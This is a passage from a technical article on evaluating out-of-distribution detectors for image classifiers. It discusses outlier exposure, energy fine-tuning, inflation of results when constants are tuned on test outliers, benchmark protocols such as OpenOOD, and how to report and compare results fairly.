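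The plain classifier was usually more confident about flowers than about apple leaves, so its AUROC was below 50%, and outlier exposure doubled it. Shah achieved much of this improvement without outliers by replacing the softmax with a separate yes/no output for each class, so that all five outputs could be "no". This change alone raised the AUROC on flowers to 79.4%, about three points lower than with outlier exposure.

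The network with the outlier class detected almost all the test outliers, although its training outliers came from a different dataset. Shah treats this result as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison because the method has labelled outliers. However, exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 pictures and also treated them as outliers. The network with the outlier class also had yes/no outputs and started again from the ImageNet weights, whereas the exposure network kept its softmax and started from the finished leaf classifier. Because of these differences, the experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from the extra class.

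The difference between the tasks probably explains why an outlier class did so well here and so badly with porcupines. All the ID pictures show apple leaves, so nearly any other photograph differs from them in the same obvious way. A network can learn what an apple leaf looks like and put everything else in the outlier class. With keyboards and porcupines, the known classes have little in common, and two kinds of outlier are not enough to teach the network where each known class ends.

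The same reasoning limits how far the result applies to an orchard. Flowers were the closest outliers in the test, but a grower's app is more likely to be given a photo of a pear leaf or an apple disease outside the five classes. A network that has learned to recognise apple leaves would probably accept the unfamiliar disease. The rarer classes in the original dataset, which Shah left out of the task, would make a harder and more relevant test. Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the exposure set for flowers, since images from different sources can still belong to the same class.

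### Training on energy

Energy fine-tuning, the best method in Shah's comparison apart from the outlier class, changes what exposure asks of the network. The energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

where the fᵢ are the logits. Familiar inputs tend to have large logits and therefore low energy. The softmax discards this information. Ten logits of 0 and ten logits of 10 both give a uniform prediction, but their energies are −2.3 and −12.3. Ordinary exposure is satisfied with either, while energy fine-tuning pushes outliers towards the higher energy.

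It does so by adding two penalties to the usual loss, one for ID pictures and one for outliers:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² and max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The loss penalizes an ID picture if its energy is above m_in, and an outlier if its energy is below m_out. If m_in is −10 and m_out is −4, an outlier with an energy of −7 adds 3² = 9 to the loss before weighting, and one with an energy of −3 adds nothing. Shah set m_in to the median energy of held-out leaves and m_out to the median energy of held-out ImageNet-O pictures, both under the original classifier.

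The training was necessary for the improvement. Scoring the original classifier with energy gave an AUROC of 40.4% on flowers, no better than MSP. After fine-tuning, the AUROC was 95.2%, about 13 points higher than with ordinary exposure, but accuracy was about one point lower. A single study of one leaf dataset does not show that energy is better in general, but the method needs the same data as ordinary exposure and is easy to try alongside it.

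### When exposure is worth its cost

The training takes fairly little compute. In Li and colleagues' set-up, each step used 128 ID pictures and 256 outliers, three times as many pictures as usual, but fine-tuning needs only a few passes. Collecting and filtering the exposure set usually takes more work, especially for a classifier with hundreds of classes. The developer also can no longer use those outliers to test how the classifier handles new classes, and the classifier may lose accuracy on known objects that look different from the training pictures.

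Exposure is most likely to be worthwhile when the known classes are few or closely related and the developer can collect outliers similar to those expected in use. For example, the developer of an orchard app could expose the network to pear and cherry leaves, other garden plants, hands and tools, while keeping plum leaves for testing. General pictures from the web would help the network detect cars and furniture as outliers, but there is little reason to expect them to help with an unfamiliar leaf disease.

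The case for training on known outliers is weak for a classifier with a thousand everyday classes, because a clean exposure set is hard to build and the measured gains are small or negative. It is also weak when the main risk is a new member of a narrow group, such as an unknown bird species, unless the developer has pictures of other species that the classifier does not need to recognise. Systems that must keep working in bad weather or with new cameras need particular caution because of the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues found.

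Before using outlier exposure, a developer should compare it with the best detector that needs no exposure set, not only with MSP. If exposure barely improves detection of outliers from new sources or of new classes from the same source as the ID data, the collected outliers are more useful for testing the simpler detector.

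## Tuning a detector on sample outliers

Setting a score's constants on sample outliers makes the detector depend on those outliers, even though the classifier never trained on any.

### New constants for every test set

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's two constants, the temperature T and the size ε of the nudge to each picture, separately for each outlier dataset. Hsu, Shen and colleagues point out in *Generalized ODIN* (2020) that this gives ODIN a separate ε for each dataset. A deployed system can't switch between these values, because nobody knows which dataset the next outlier will resemble. Generalized ODIN chooses ε without outliers.

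The chosen values varied more across outlier datasets when the ID data was CIFAR-100 than when it was CIFAR-10. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, T was 1,000 for all seven outlier datasets, and ε was 0.0014 for all but the patches cropped from scenery, where it was 0. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ε ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038, and T was 1 for the two sets of random noise and 1,000 for the others.

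Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on one outlier dataset and tested it on the others, and they based their remark that the choice seems unimportant on the results. With the DenseNet, ODIN missed 14.9% of shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures after tuning on the scenery patches and 7.5% after tuning on any of the other datasets. The MSP baseline missed 40.7%. A bad choice could therefore double the misses and still leave ODIN well ahead of MSP. But they ran this check only with CIFAR-10, where the best constants were nearly the same across outlier datasets.

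The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues has more to fit. Its full version computes a distance score M_ℓ at each of several layers and adds them up with weights:

M(x) = Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x), summed over the layers ℓ

To find the weights, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate 1,000 ID pictures from 1,000 pictures of the outlier dataset they were about to test on. This could give more weight to whichever layers reacted to that dataset. They also tried tuning on adversarial examples in place of the outlier pictures. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with each way of tuning.

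| Test outliers | MSP | ODIN, tuned on test dataset | ODIN, adversarial | Mahalanobis, tuned on test dataset | Mahalanobis, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 79.5% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.2% | 87.6% | 83.6% | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| Scenery | 75.8% | 85.6% | 81.9% | 98.2% | 82.3% |

Without samples of the test dataset for tuning, the Mahalanobis detector lost between 10 and 16 points, and ODIN did worse than MSP at detecting house numbers. Some of this loss may come from the adversarial examples, which can be poor substitutes for real outliers. A developer with real outliers from a different source might do better. The loss also depends on the ID data. When the same kind of network classified house numbers, the Mahalanobis detector lost less than two points on every outlier dataset.

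### OD-test

OD-test, the evaluation scheme by Shafaei and colleagues, addresses the problem by adding a third dataset. It works as follows:

1. Train the detector's underlying model on the ID data. This leaves some things open, such as a threshold or a set of weights.
2. Settle these using held-out ID data and one outlier dataset.
3. Measure accuracy on new ID data and a different outlier dataset, with equal weight on the two kinds of input, so that guessing gives 50%.
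4. Repeat this for every permitted choice of ID data, tuning outliers and test outliers, and average the results.

For MSP, step 2 only sets the threshold. At the other extreme, a network is trained directly to tell ID data from the tuning outliers, so every weight depends on those outliers.

Shafaei and colleagues tested detectors on 308 combinations of three datasets, drawn from seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise. For comparison, they also ran the usual test, in which the tuning and test outliers come from the same dataset, on all 46 possible pairs. The directly trained network was almost perfect on the pairs but averaged 68% accuracy on the triplets. In general, detectors with more to fit lost more accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was still below 80%.

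These results are from 2019, so the percentages are weak evidence about current networks and detectors. They also don't distinguish a badly placed threshold from a score that fails to separate new outliers from ID data. Suppose all ID examples score below 0.3 and all tuning outliers score above 0.9, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.6. If the test outliers all score 0.5, the detector misses every one and its accuracy is 50%, although its AUROC is 100%. Setting the threshold on ID data alone would have avoided this failure, but it wouldn't help if the score didn't separate the new outliers at all.

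### Separate validation outliers

Running hundreds of combinations takes a lot of work, and most papers now follow a simpler arrangement from OpenOOD v1.5. For each ID dataset, Zhang and colleagues set aside one group of tuning outliers that share no classes with the test outliers. They use 1,000 pictures from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for both CIFAR benchmarks, and 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs, for ImageNet. The developer keeps the constants with the best AUROC on this group and uses them in every test.

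This removes the main fault of the 2017 and 2018 experiments, since a detector gets one set of constants per classifier instead of one per test set. The older detectors look much weaker under the new rules. On CIFAR-10, ODIN scored 82.9% on near-OOD classes and 88.0% on far-OOD classes, both below MSP, though it still beat MSP on ImageNet's far-OOD classes. The Mahalanobis detector did worse with several layers combined than with only the last layer in all eight comparisons, whereas combining layers had improved it in 2018. Zhang and colleagues also used different networks and their own code, so the change in tuning may not explain the whole difference, but it is the most likely reason for the reversal.

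The tuning outliers share no classes with the test outliers, but they sometimes come from the same dataset. Tiny ImageNet supplies both tuning outliers and a test set for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O does the same for ImageNet. A detector that has adapted to the look of either dataset therefore scores somewhat higher on the test.

Papers from 2026 still use separate validation outliers. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) requires the validation and test outliers to have no labels in common. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the OpenOOD groups to choose two constants together from 80 combinations, and repeats the search for each ImageNet network.

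### Inflation and the hold-out protocol

None of these arrangements measures how much of a fitted detector's result depends on having seen the test dataset. Lee and Kang designed an experiment to do that. They split the ID evaluation data into halves A and B, and each outlier dataset t into halves tₐ and t_b. They then fitted the same kind of score in two ways:

w(t) = AUROC on B and t_b of the score fitted on A and tₐ

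h(t) = AUROC on B and t_b of the score fitted on A and the first halves of all the other outlier datasets

The first is the within protocol and the second is the hold-out protocol. If t is a set of textures, for example, the within protocol fits the score on half of the textures. The hold-out protocol fits it on plants and other objects but no pictures from the texture dataset. Both use the same test pictures, none of which were in either fit. The inflation is the average difference over the set T of outlier datasets:

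I = (1/|T|) Σₜ (w(t) − h(t))

Lee and Kang measured this inflation on 11 public ImageNet networks with five outlier datasets, and on six CIFAR-100 architectures with six outlier datasets. They trained each CIFAR-100 architecture three times and averaged the results. Their baseline was VarRatio, the score with no constant to tune, so its inflation is zero by definition.

The simplest of their larger fits is a linear score, which multiplies each of the network's features by a weight and adds the results. The weights come from ridge regression, a standard method that keeps them from growing too large. Other fits used 13 summary values instead of the features, such as the distance to the nearest class, the energy, and the gap between the two largest logits. The table gives average AUROCs under the within and hold-out protocols.

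| What the developer fits | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Linear score on 13 summary values | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Neural network on 13 summary values | 93.4% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 79.8% |
| Linear score on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |
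| Neural network on all features | 99.1% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 74.5% |

On ImageNet, the linear score on all features still beats VarRatio when the test dataset is new to it, so some of what it learned from the outliers carries over. On CIFAR-100 it falls well below VarRatio, so a developer who trusted the within result would install a detector worse than one built without outliers.

The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. When the ImageNet detector accepts 95% of the ID data, it misses 5% of the outliers under the within protocol and 35% under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, the miss rate rises from 26% to 80%, compared with 73% for VarRatio.

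The fit must be learning which objects are in a dataset, or at least which known classes they resemble, in addition to any effects of cameras and file formats. On ImageNet, the linear score's inflation was largest, at 15 points, for the hard SSB set, which comes from the larger version of ImageNet and so has much the same kind of pictures as the ID data. It was smallest, at about three points, for OpenImage-O.

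### Why class identity matters more than the number of parameters

Lee and Kang tested whether inflation comes from overfitting by scores with too many parameters. They kept the 13 summary values as the input and replaced the linear score with increasingly large neural networks. As the number of parameters grew from 13 to about 540,000, the inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the hold-out AUROC barely changed.

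Changing the input had a much greater effect. The summary values show how close a picture is to the known classes, but not which class it is close to. When Lee and Kang replaced them with 13 random combinations of the network's features, which do contain that information, the inflation rose from 1.9 to 10.9 points on ImageNet and from 4.8 to 20.4 on CIFAR-100. The linear score had 13 weights in both cases.

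A score fitted on one kind of outlier may fail on another if it depends on which class each distance belongs to. Suppose the known classes are cats, dogs and trucks, and a developer fits a linear score on a picture's squared distances to them, in that order. Leopards have distances of 12, 20 and 40, and excavators have distances of 40, 20 and 12. A score fitted on leopards may flag pictures that are far from the trucks, which is useless for finding excavators. If the developer first sorts each list from smallest to largest, both become 12, 20 and 40, so a score fitted on one applies equally to the other.

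Lee and Kang compared linear scores fitted on sorted and unsorted lists of the same numbers, using the same number of weights for both. Sorting reduced the average inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100, and it reduced inflation for all 17 networks.

However, low inflation doesn't by itself make a detector better. Under the hold-out protocol, the unsorted lists were slightly better on ImageNet (90.1% vs. 88.9%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (76.1% vs. 80.0%). A developer choosing between two fits should compare their hold-out AUROCs, since one fit's AUROC can drop a lot when the dataset changes and still be higher than the other's.

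For linear scores, the effect can be written as a formula. Let Δₜ be the displacement from the average ID input to the average input of outlier dataset t, with lengths measured as in the Mahalanobis distance. A score fitted on t rises along Δₜ itself, so it picks up the displacement's full length. A score fitted on the other datasets rises along their average displacement. If the angle between the two directions is θₜ, that score picks up only ‖Δₜ‖ cos θₜ, and the difference is

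d′(within) − d′(hold-out) = ‖Δₜ‖ (1 − cos θₜ)

Here d′ is the gap between the average scores of outliers and ID data, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a displacement of length 2, the within AUROC is 92.1%. The hold-out AUROC is 89.8% if cos θₜ is 0.9 and 71.4% if it is 0.4.

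Lee and Kang found average cosines close to those two on ImageNet, 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. The formula also explains why inflation rises when a score uses more features, since each feature can lengthen the displacement. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.97. The formula assumes a linear score and equal spread in the ID data and the outliers, so it applies to neural networks only by analogy.

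Fitting on more outlier datasets reduces the inflation, because their average direction then depends less on any one of them. With the unsorted lists, the inflation fell from 13.7 to 8.3 points on ImageNet when the number of datasets rose from one to four, and from 25.9 to 16.8 points on CIFAR-100 when it rose from one to five. The inflation was still falling at the largest number of datasets the benchmarks allowed, so nobody knows how far a much larger collection would reduce it.

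### Why one constant did no harm

Lee and Kang also tested a milder form of tuning that is closer to current practice. The score was the smallest class distance minus α times the variance of the distances, and they tuned only α. They chose α from 26 values on the dataset that OpenOOD designates for validation, then used it on all the test sets. The average inflation relative to choosing α on the other test datasets was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

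One reason is that α only sets how much the variance counts relative to the smallest distance. Neither quantity shows which class a picture is close to, so no value of α can tune the score to leopards in particular.

The other reason is that the dataset used to choose α was only one of several test sets. For ImageNet it was OpenImage-O, one of five, and for CIFAR-100 it was Tiny ImageNet, one of six. As the table shows, choosing α on the test dataset inflated the result by only 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Averaged over all the test sets, a single overlap could add only about 0.1 and 0.3 points, so the result was bound to be small unless the validation dataset was an unusually good or bad guide to the others. The average also hides some variation, since the CIFAR-100 architectures ranged from −1.2 to 0.5.

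Tuning had little benefit here, even though it didn't inflate the results. The tuned score reached 89.4% on ImageNet and 80.7% on CIFAR-100, while VarRatio reached 89.1% and 80.8% without using any outliers. A developer who followed the strict rule would have lost at most 0.3 percentage points in this comparison.

### A rule for tuning

Based on this evidence, a developer who wants to tune on outliers should tune only one constant, use outliers from a source that supplies none of the test outliers, and keep the same value for every test. The threshold should be set on ID data. A developer who fits more than one constant, such as weights for several scores or layers, should use the hold-out protocol. This means leaving out each outlier dataset in turn, averaging the AUROCs on the datasets left out, and keeping the fit only if that average is higher than the average for a score with nothing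 to fit.

If the fit passes, the developer can use all the outlier datasets for the final version, which will probably make it slightly better than the average. But a developer who tries twenty fits and keeps the best one has also used the left-out datasets for selection, and needs one more dataset, untouched until the end, for a fair estimate.

The rule has less support for scores other than the one Lee and Kang tuned. Tuning even one constant can make detection worse if the tuning outliers are unrepresentative. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning ODIN on the scenery patches changed ε but not T, and it doubled the miss rate on the shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures. Tuning two or three constants may be as safe as tuning one if they affect only quantities that hide class identity, but nobody has measured how much the 80-combination search in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling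 for Out-of-Distribution Detection* inflates the results. Lee and Kang's evidence also comes from two image benchmarks, and the inflation was much larger on one than on the other.

For a hospital that mostly expects more wrist X-rays from its own machines, the within AUROC is a fairer estimate than the hold-out result.

### Labelling results that used the test outliers

Domain generalisation is a neighbouring field in which a classifier trains on some kinds of data, such as photographs and sketches, and must then work on another, such as paintings. Researchers in this field also have to choose settings without data from the target domain, but some use the test domain anyway. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They recommend that researchers state explicitly when results depend on it and set limits on access to the test domain.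 They also consider a method incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings.

Lee and Kang argue that OOD detection has not adopted this norm. Zhang and colleagues called tuning on test outliers an erroneous practice, but banning it doesn't settle how to interpret the many published results that came from it. Under a labelling norm, ODIN's original figures could stay in the literature as estimates of what the method can do with the best constants for each outlier dataset, but they couldn't appear in the same column as the results of a detector with one fixed setting.

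Oracle results can also be useful if they are labelled as such. Anthony and colleagues found that conclusions about a detector can depend heavily on its settings, so they tested between 210 and 695 settings of the nearest-neighbour score and, for each type of outlier, kept the one with the best average result. Choosing settings this way makes it less likely that a detector does badly on, say, black ink only because of an unlucky setting, but it doesn't show how well the detector would do if a developer had to choose the setting in advance.

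*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) estimates the possible leakage from oracle selection by comparing it with selection on data like the training data. The gap shrank when the same settings had to serve several test domains, so the paper recommends testing on more than one domain. The same reasoning favours OpenOOD's arrangement over ODIN's original one, because a single pair of constants shared by seven outlier datasets can be fitted much less closely to any one of them than a pair chosen for that dataset alone.

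## Comparing detectors fairly

Zhang and colleagues looked at the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets, so many published scores are not directly comparable. Even when two detectors are tested on the same outliers, their scores are not directly comparable if one trained on thousands of known outliers and the other on none. Researchers disagree about how to make such a comparison fair.

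### Equal data or declared data

One view is that every method should have the same data and splits, so that any difference in the results comes from the methods. *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (2023) applies this to a method that makes its own training outliers. The three methods compared with it need a ready-made exposure set, so they train on the same outlier distribution that the new method starts from.

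The other view is that methods may use different data if papers declare it and rank the results separately. Zhang and colleagues use the same ID splits for all methods but list those that train on outliers separately. *AP-OOD* (2026), which covers text models, likewise treats detection with and without known outliers as separate settings.

On CIFAR-100 in OpenOOD v1.5, outlier exposure has a higher AUROC than RMDS on near-OOD classes (88.3% vs. 80.2%) but a lower one on far-OOD classes (81.4% vs. 82.9%). RMDS is a post-hoc score that compares the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with the distance to the in-distribution data as a whole.

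Removing the exposure set would equalise the data, but it would leave an ordinary classifier and nothing to compare. Alternatively, the post-hoc method could use the same outliers, for example by fitting a linear score on them as Lee and Kang did. The comparison then shows which method learns more from a given set of outliers. That helps a developer who already has the outliers, but not one deciding whether to collect them.

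The result also depends on which outliers the methods are trained on. In *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on very small synthetic datasets. The AUROC was 63.4% without outlier exposure, 66.3% with exposure to house numbers and 70.1% with exposure to 300,000 random images. Wang and colleagues attribute the success of the same random images in their own tests to a larger overlap with the test outliers. Two papers that report "outlier exposure" may therefore differ mainly in their exposure sets. Even a shared set can favour one method, particularly if it was that method's starting point.

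Separate rankings avoid this problem, but the developer can't use them to choose between RMDS and the exposure-trained network. The groups are also coarse, since the post-hoc group in OpenOOD v1.5 includes both MSP, which has nothing to tune, and scores with constants tuned on validation outliers. Those outliers also influenced the choice of the classifier's checkpoint, so even the MSP result depends partly on them.

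When comparing two ways of using outliers, it is better to give both the same data, but when comparing whole detectors, it is better to let the data differ and report what each detector used. A developer who wants to know whether exposure is worthwhile should test an untuned post-hoc score, a score fitted on the exposure set, and the exposure-trained network, all on the same test outliers. Retraining the classifier is unnecessary if the fitted score does as well as the exposure-trained network, and the exposure set is unnecessary too if the untuned score does as well as both.

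The exposure set should also be no more similar to the test outliers than to the outliers the detector will meet in deployment. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* requires a detector tested on near-OOD data to take its exposure set from the far-OOD group, and vice versa. Under this rule, outlier exposure could not have benefited from the similarity between its training outliers and Tiny ImageNet. However, the near-OOD group is often smaller, so a detector tested on far-OOD data may have fewer outliers to learn from.

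Conclusions about outlier exposure have changed once with the test protocol. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, concluded that extra data "seems not necessary or requires further exploration", but in version 1.5, outlier exposure performed best on near-OOD classes. The first version trained each method only once, which is weak evidence for a general conclusion. Its training and test classes also overlapped, but that cannot explain the more negative conclusion, because the overlap should have helped outlier exposure.

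### A disclosure table

Whichever view a researcher takes, readers need to know where outliers entered a detector's development. A paper could show this in a short table. The example below describes an invented detector that works with an apple-leaf classifier and reaches an AUROC of 96% on plum leaves.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The dataset, and whether anyone searched it for the test classes | ImageNet with its 1,000 labels; no label names plum leaves, but nobody searched the pictures |
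| Exposure set | Classes, source and size | 2,000 pictures of pear and cherry leaves from the same orchards as the apple leaves |
| Tuning outliers | Classes, source, and what they set | 200 quince leaves from the same orchards, used to set the weight of the exposure loss |
| Checkpoint choice | The data and measure used | Highest AUROC on the quince leaves |
| Threshold | The data and target rate | Flags 5% of 1,000 held-out apple leaves |
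| Test outliers | Classes, source, and number of tests run | 500 plum leaves from the same orchards, tested once |
| Strength of separation | Shared images, classes and sources | No shared images or classes; same source throughout |

The result supports the claim that a detector trained on two kinds of leaf can flag another kind from the same orchards. It does not show that the detector would flag an unfamiliar apple disease, or plum leaves photographed elsewhere with other cameras. Plum leaves may not have been new to the network, because ImageNet may contain some under other labels. Without a result for a post-hoc score on the same plum leaves, we also cannot tell whether exposure helped.

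Changing even one row can change which claim the result supports. If the developer had tuned on plum leaves instead of quince leaves, the result would show only that the detector works on a kind of outlier already used to build it. If the exposure and tuning rows were empty and the checkpoint had been trained only on apple leaves, the same 96% would support the broader claim that the strict rule allows.

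### Twenty-one detectors on 56 networks

The table should also name the recipe used to train the classifier, because the recipe affects even detectors that use no outliers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* isolated this effect by comparing 56 networks with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and the same ID data (ImageNet). It tested 21 post-hoc detectors on these networks, using eight test datasets that ranged from lookalike classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images. The table below shows five of the networks, with the AUROC averaged over all detectors and test datasets.

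| Training recipe | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix (mixes altered copies of a picture) | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| MixUp (blends two pictures) | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| SupCon (groups pictures of the same class in feature space) | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| timm A1 (a modern high-accuracy recipe) | 80.1% | 84.7% |
| TorchVision 2 (MixUp and several other techniques) | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The AugMix, MixUp and SupCon networks are almost equally accurate, yet their average AUROCs span more than ten points. The TorchVision 2 network is the most accurate of the five but the worst at detecting out-of-distribution data.

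The recipe also changes which detector is best. In the study, the type of test outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the particular combination of network and detector for 21%, and the choice of detector on its own for only 7%. SCALE, which rescales the network's features, had the best average rank, but this was 5.2 out of 21 (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 6.2), so it was by no means the best choice for every network.

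SCALE, ASH and ReAct performed at or near their best on the network trained with the original recipe, which researchers most often use to develop and test detectors. All three depend on the size of the network's internal values. Recipes such as MixUp compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so these detectors lose part of the signal they rely on. GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers, was less sensitive to the training recipe. Its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the original one.

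GRAM's results also show how much a ranking depends on the test sets. Its average rank in this study was 6.5, well ahead of MSP. But when Zhang and colleagues tested GRAM on ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50, its AUROC was 61.7% on near-OOD classes and 79.7% on far-OOD ones, far below MSP. Their tests did not include digits, clothing or synthetic images, where access to earlier layers seems to help. Differences in code may also have contributed to the gap between the two studies.

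The study examines only one architecture in detail and makes a preliminary check on vision transformers. It describes its detectors as needing no OOD samples, but it tuned the ones that have adjustable constants on a validation set that included some. A disclosure table should list this in its tuning row. The study still shows that developers should compare detectors on the network they will deploy, and that a paper proposing a new detector should test it on networks trained with several recipes.

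### When a whole field reuses the same outliers

A paper's results can benefit from the test outliers even if they were kept out of training and tuning. Suppose 40 research groups each invent a detector without tuning on the public test set, and all 40 detectors are equally good, with a true AUROC of 80%. Chance shifts each test score, with a standard deviation of one point, so the best of the 40 will score about 82% on average. If only that group publishes, the test set has been used to select a detector, and readers see a two-point improvement that would disappear on new outliers.

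The effect can build up over time, because later groups start from the published winner and keep the changes that raise its score on the same textures and house numbers. This can happen even without luck, since a design idea may help with textures and researchers will keep it whether or not it helps with anything else. A developer who takes a detector from a public ranking therefore inherits a choice that depended on outliers, even if they follow the strict rule from then on.

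There is some indirect evidence that this happens in OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues found that progress on ImageNet had been slower for near-OOD classes than for far-OOD ones, and suggest this may be partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD datasets. But near-OOD detection is also harder, which could explain the difference by itself. ASH, SCALE and ReAct perform well on the most popular network, which fits the same pattern, though researchers may have adapted their methods to that network as well as to a set of outliers.

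*Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested leading pretrained models on new datasets made for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 30-class version of ImageNet. Performance dropped significantly, and the paper concludes that gains on existing benchmarks do not necessarily make a detector more useful in practice. The new datasets contain realistic changes in the data that the old ones lacked, so a detector could do worse on them even if nobody had seen the old test sets. TheNew results therefore do not measure the effect of using the old test sets repeatedly.

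To measure the effect, researchers would need to collect new outliers in the same way as the old ones and rerun published detectors on both. If recent detectors lost more performance than early ones, repeated use of the old outliers would be the likely cause. No such study of OOD detection seems to exist, so the size of the effect is unknown. Matching the old data closely enough would be difficult. For example, ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of pictures of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as ID data with a shifted appearance.

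One remedy is a hidden test set, where an organiser keeps the outliers private, runs the submitted detectors and limits how often each group can submit. This slows adaptation to the outliers but doesn't stop it, since every published score reveals a little about them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the pictures for known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues could find such objects in popular datasets only because those datasets were public. An organiser could reduce this problem by publishing each test set after retiring it.

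Another remedy is to use fresh outliers for each comparison. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) partly does this by selecting test classes of graded difficulty for each combination of classifier and score, from a pool of thousands. It criticises ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50 with a softmax score, because results on it do not reflect a model's true ability. Zhang and colleagues object that the framework is slow to run and tests different detectors on different outliers. Making a new random draw from the pool for each comparison, and testing every detector on that draw, would avoid the second problem. But the pool would still be public, and somebody would have to check each draw for known objects.

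Individual developers have an easier option. They can shortlist detectors using public benchmarks, then choose one using private outliers from their own setting, holding back some of those outliers for a final test.

### Which spread to report

Training the same network twice gives different results, so a small lead may be due to chance. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, each figure is an average over three training runs. On near-OOD classes, exposure clearly leads RMDS, by eight points, and both results vary by only about 0.1 points between runs. On far-OOD classes, RMDS leads by 1.5 points, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for exposure and 0.4 for RMDS. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.9 points, too large to tell which detector is better.

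Three runs are a minimum, and *AP-OOD* uses five independent data splits and training runs. FPR95 needs repetition even more than AUROC does, because it depends on a single point on the ROC curve. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) reports an FPR95 of 34.7% ± 5.0 for VOS and an AUROC of 91.5% ± 1.9. Its FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector misses, as in the work of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Conventions differ, so a paper also has to state which one it follows.

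The number of test pictures is usually a smaller source of error. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues cite a standard bound on the gap between an error rate measured on n independent examples and the true rate. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap is no more than

√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

For 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4 percentage points. It applies only to new pictures from the same source, not to a new outlier dataset, where results can differ by tens of points.

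An average of 85% could come from results of 84% and 86%, or from 99% and 71%, so a paper should list the result for every test dataset. It should also report variation between runs separately from variation between datasets. For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues plot the share of classes on which a detector's miss rate stays below each possible value. This shows how many kinds of outlier the detector handles well, which an average would hide. If the unknown classes come from a split of one dataset, the paper should also repeat the test on several splits.

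Detector comparisons should report a threshold-based measure, such as FPR95, alongside AUROC. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, used both measures to choose the best detector for each of nine kinds of anomaly. The best detector was the same under both measures for eight of the nine.

### Accuracy on the known classes

Comparisons should report classification accuracy alongside AUROC because a training method can improve one while lowering the other. UDG, for example, lost accuracy on ImageNet-200, which a table of AUROCs alone would not show.

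High accuracy does not guarantee good detection either. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods for training on data with wrong labels. They used no outliers to train models, set thresholds or choose checkpoints. When they corrupted CIFAR-100 labels at a rate of 50%, six of the methods had accuracies between 74.6% and 79.3%, but the AUROC of the energy score on near-OOD classes ranged from 47.8% to 77.4%. These are single runs, but a gap of about 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

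Accuracy also affects what the AUROC means. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, MSP separated outliers from correctly classified ID pictures with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. The network tends to have low confidence on pictures it misclassifies, so MSP gives them high OOD scores. For GRAM, both figures were 89.7%. An OOD test counts an alarm on a misclassified ID picture as a mistake, although a user might want that alarm. MSP distinguished correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 84.8%, while GRAM was no better than guessing. A developer who wants to catch misclassifications as well as unknown classes may therefore prefer MSP, even where its OOD result is lower.

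*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect OOD detector for two networks and 27 outlier datasets. The detector caught every outlier but none of the classifier's errors on ID data. When the OOD data were not new classes, it also rejected many inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

### Rare outliers and false alarms

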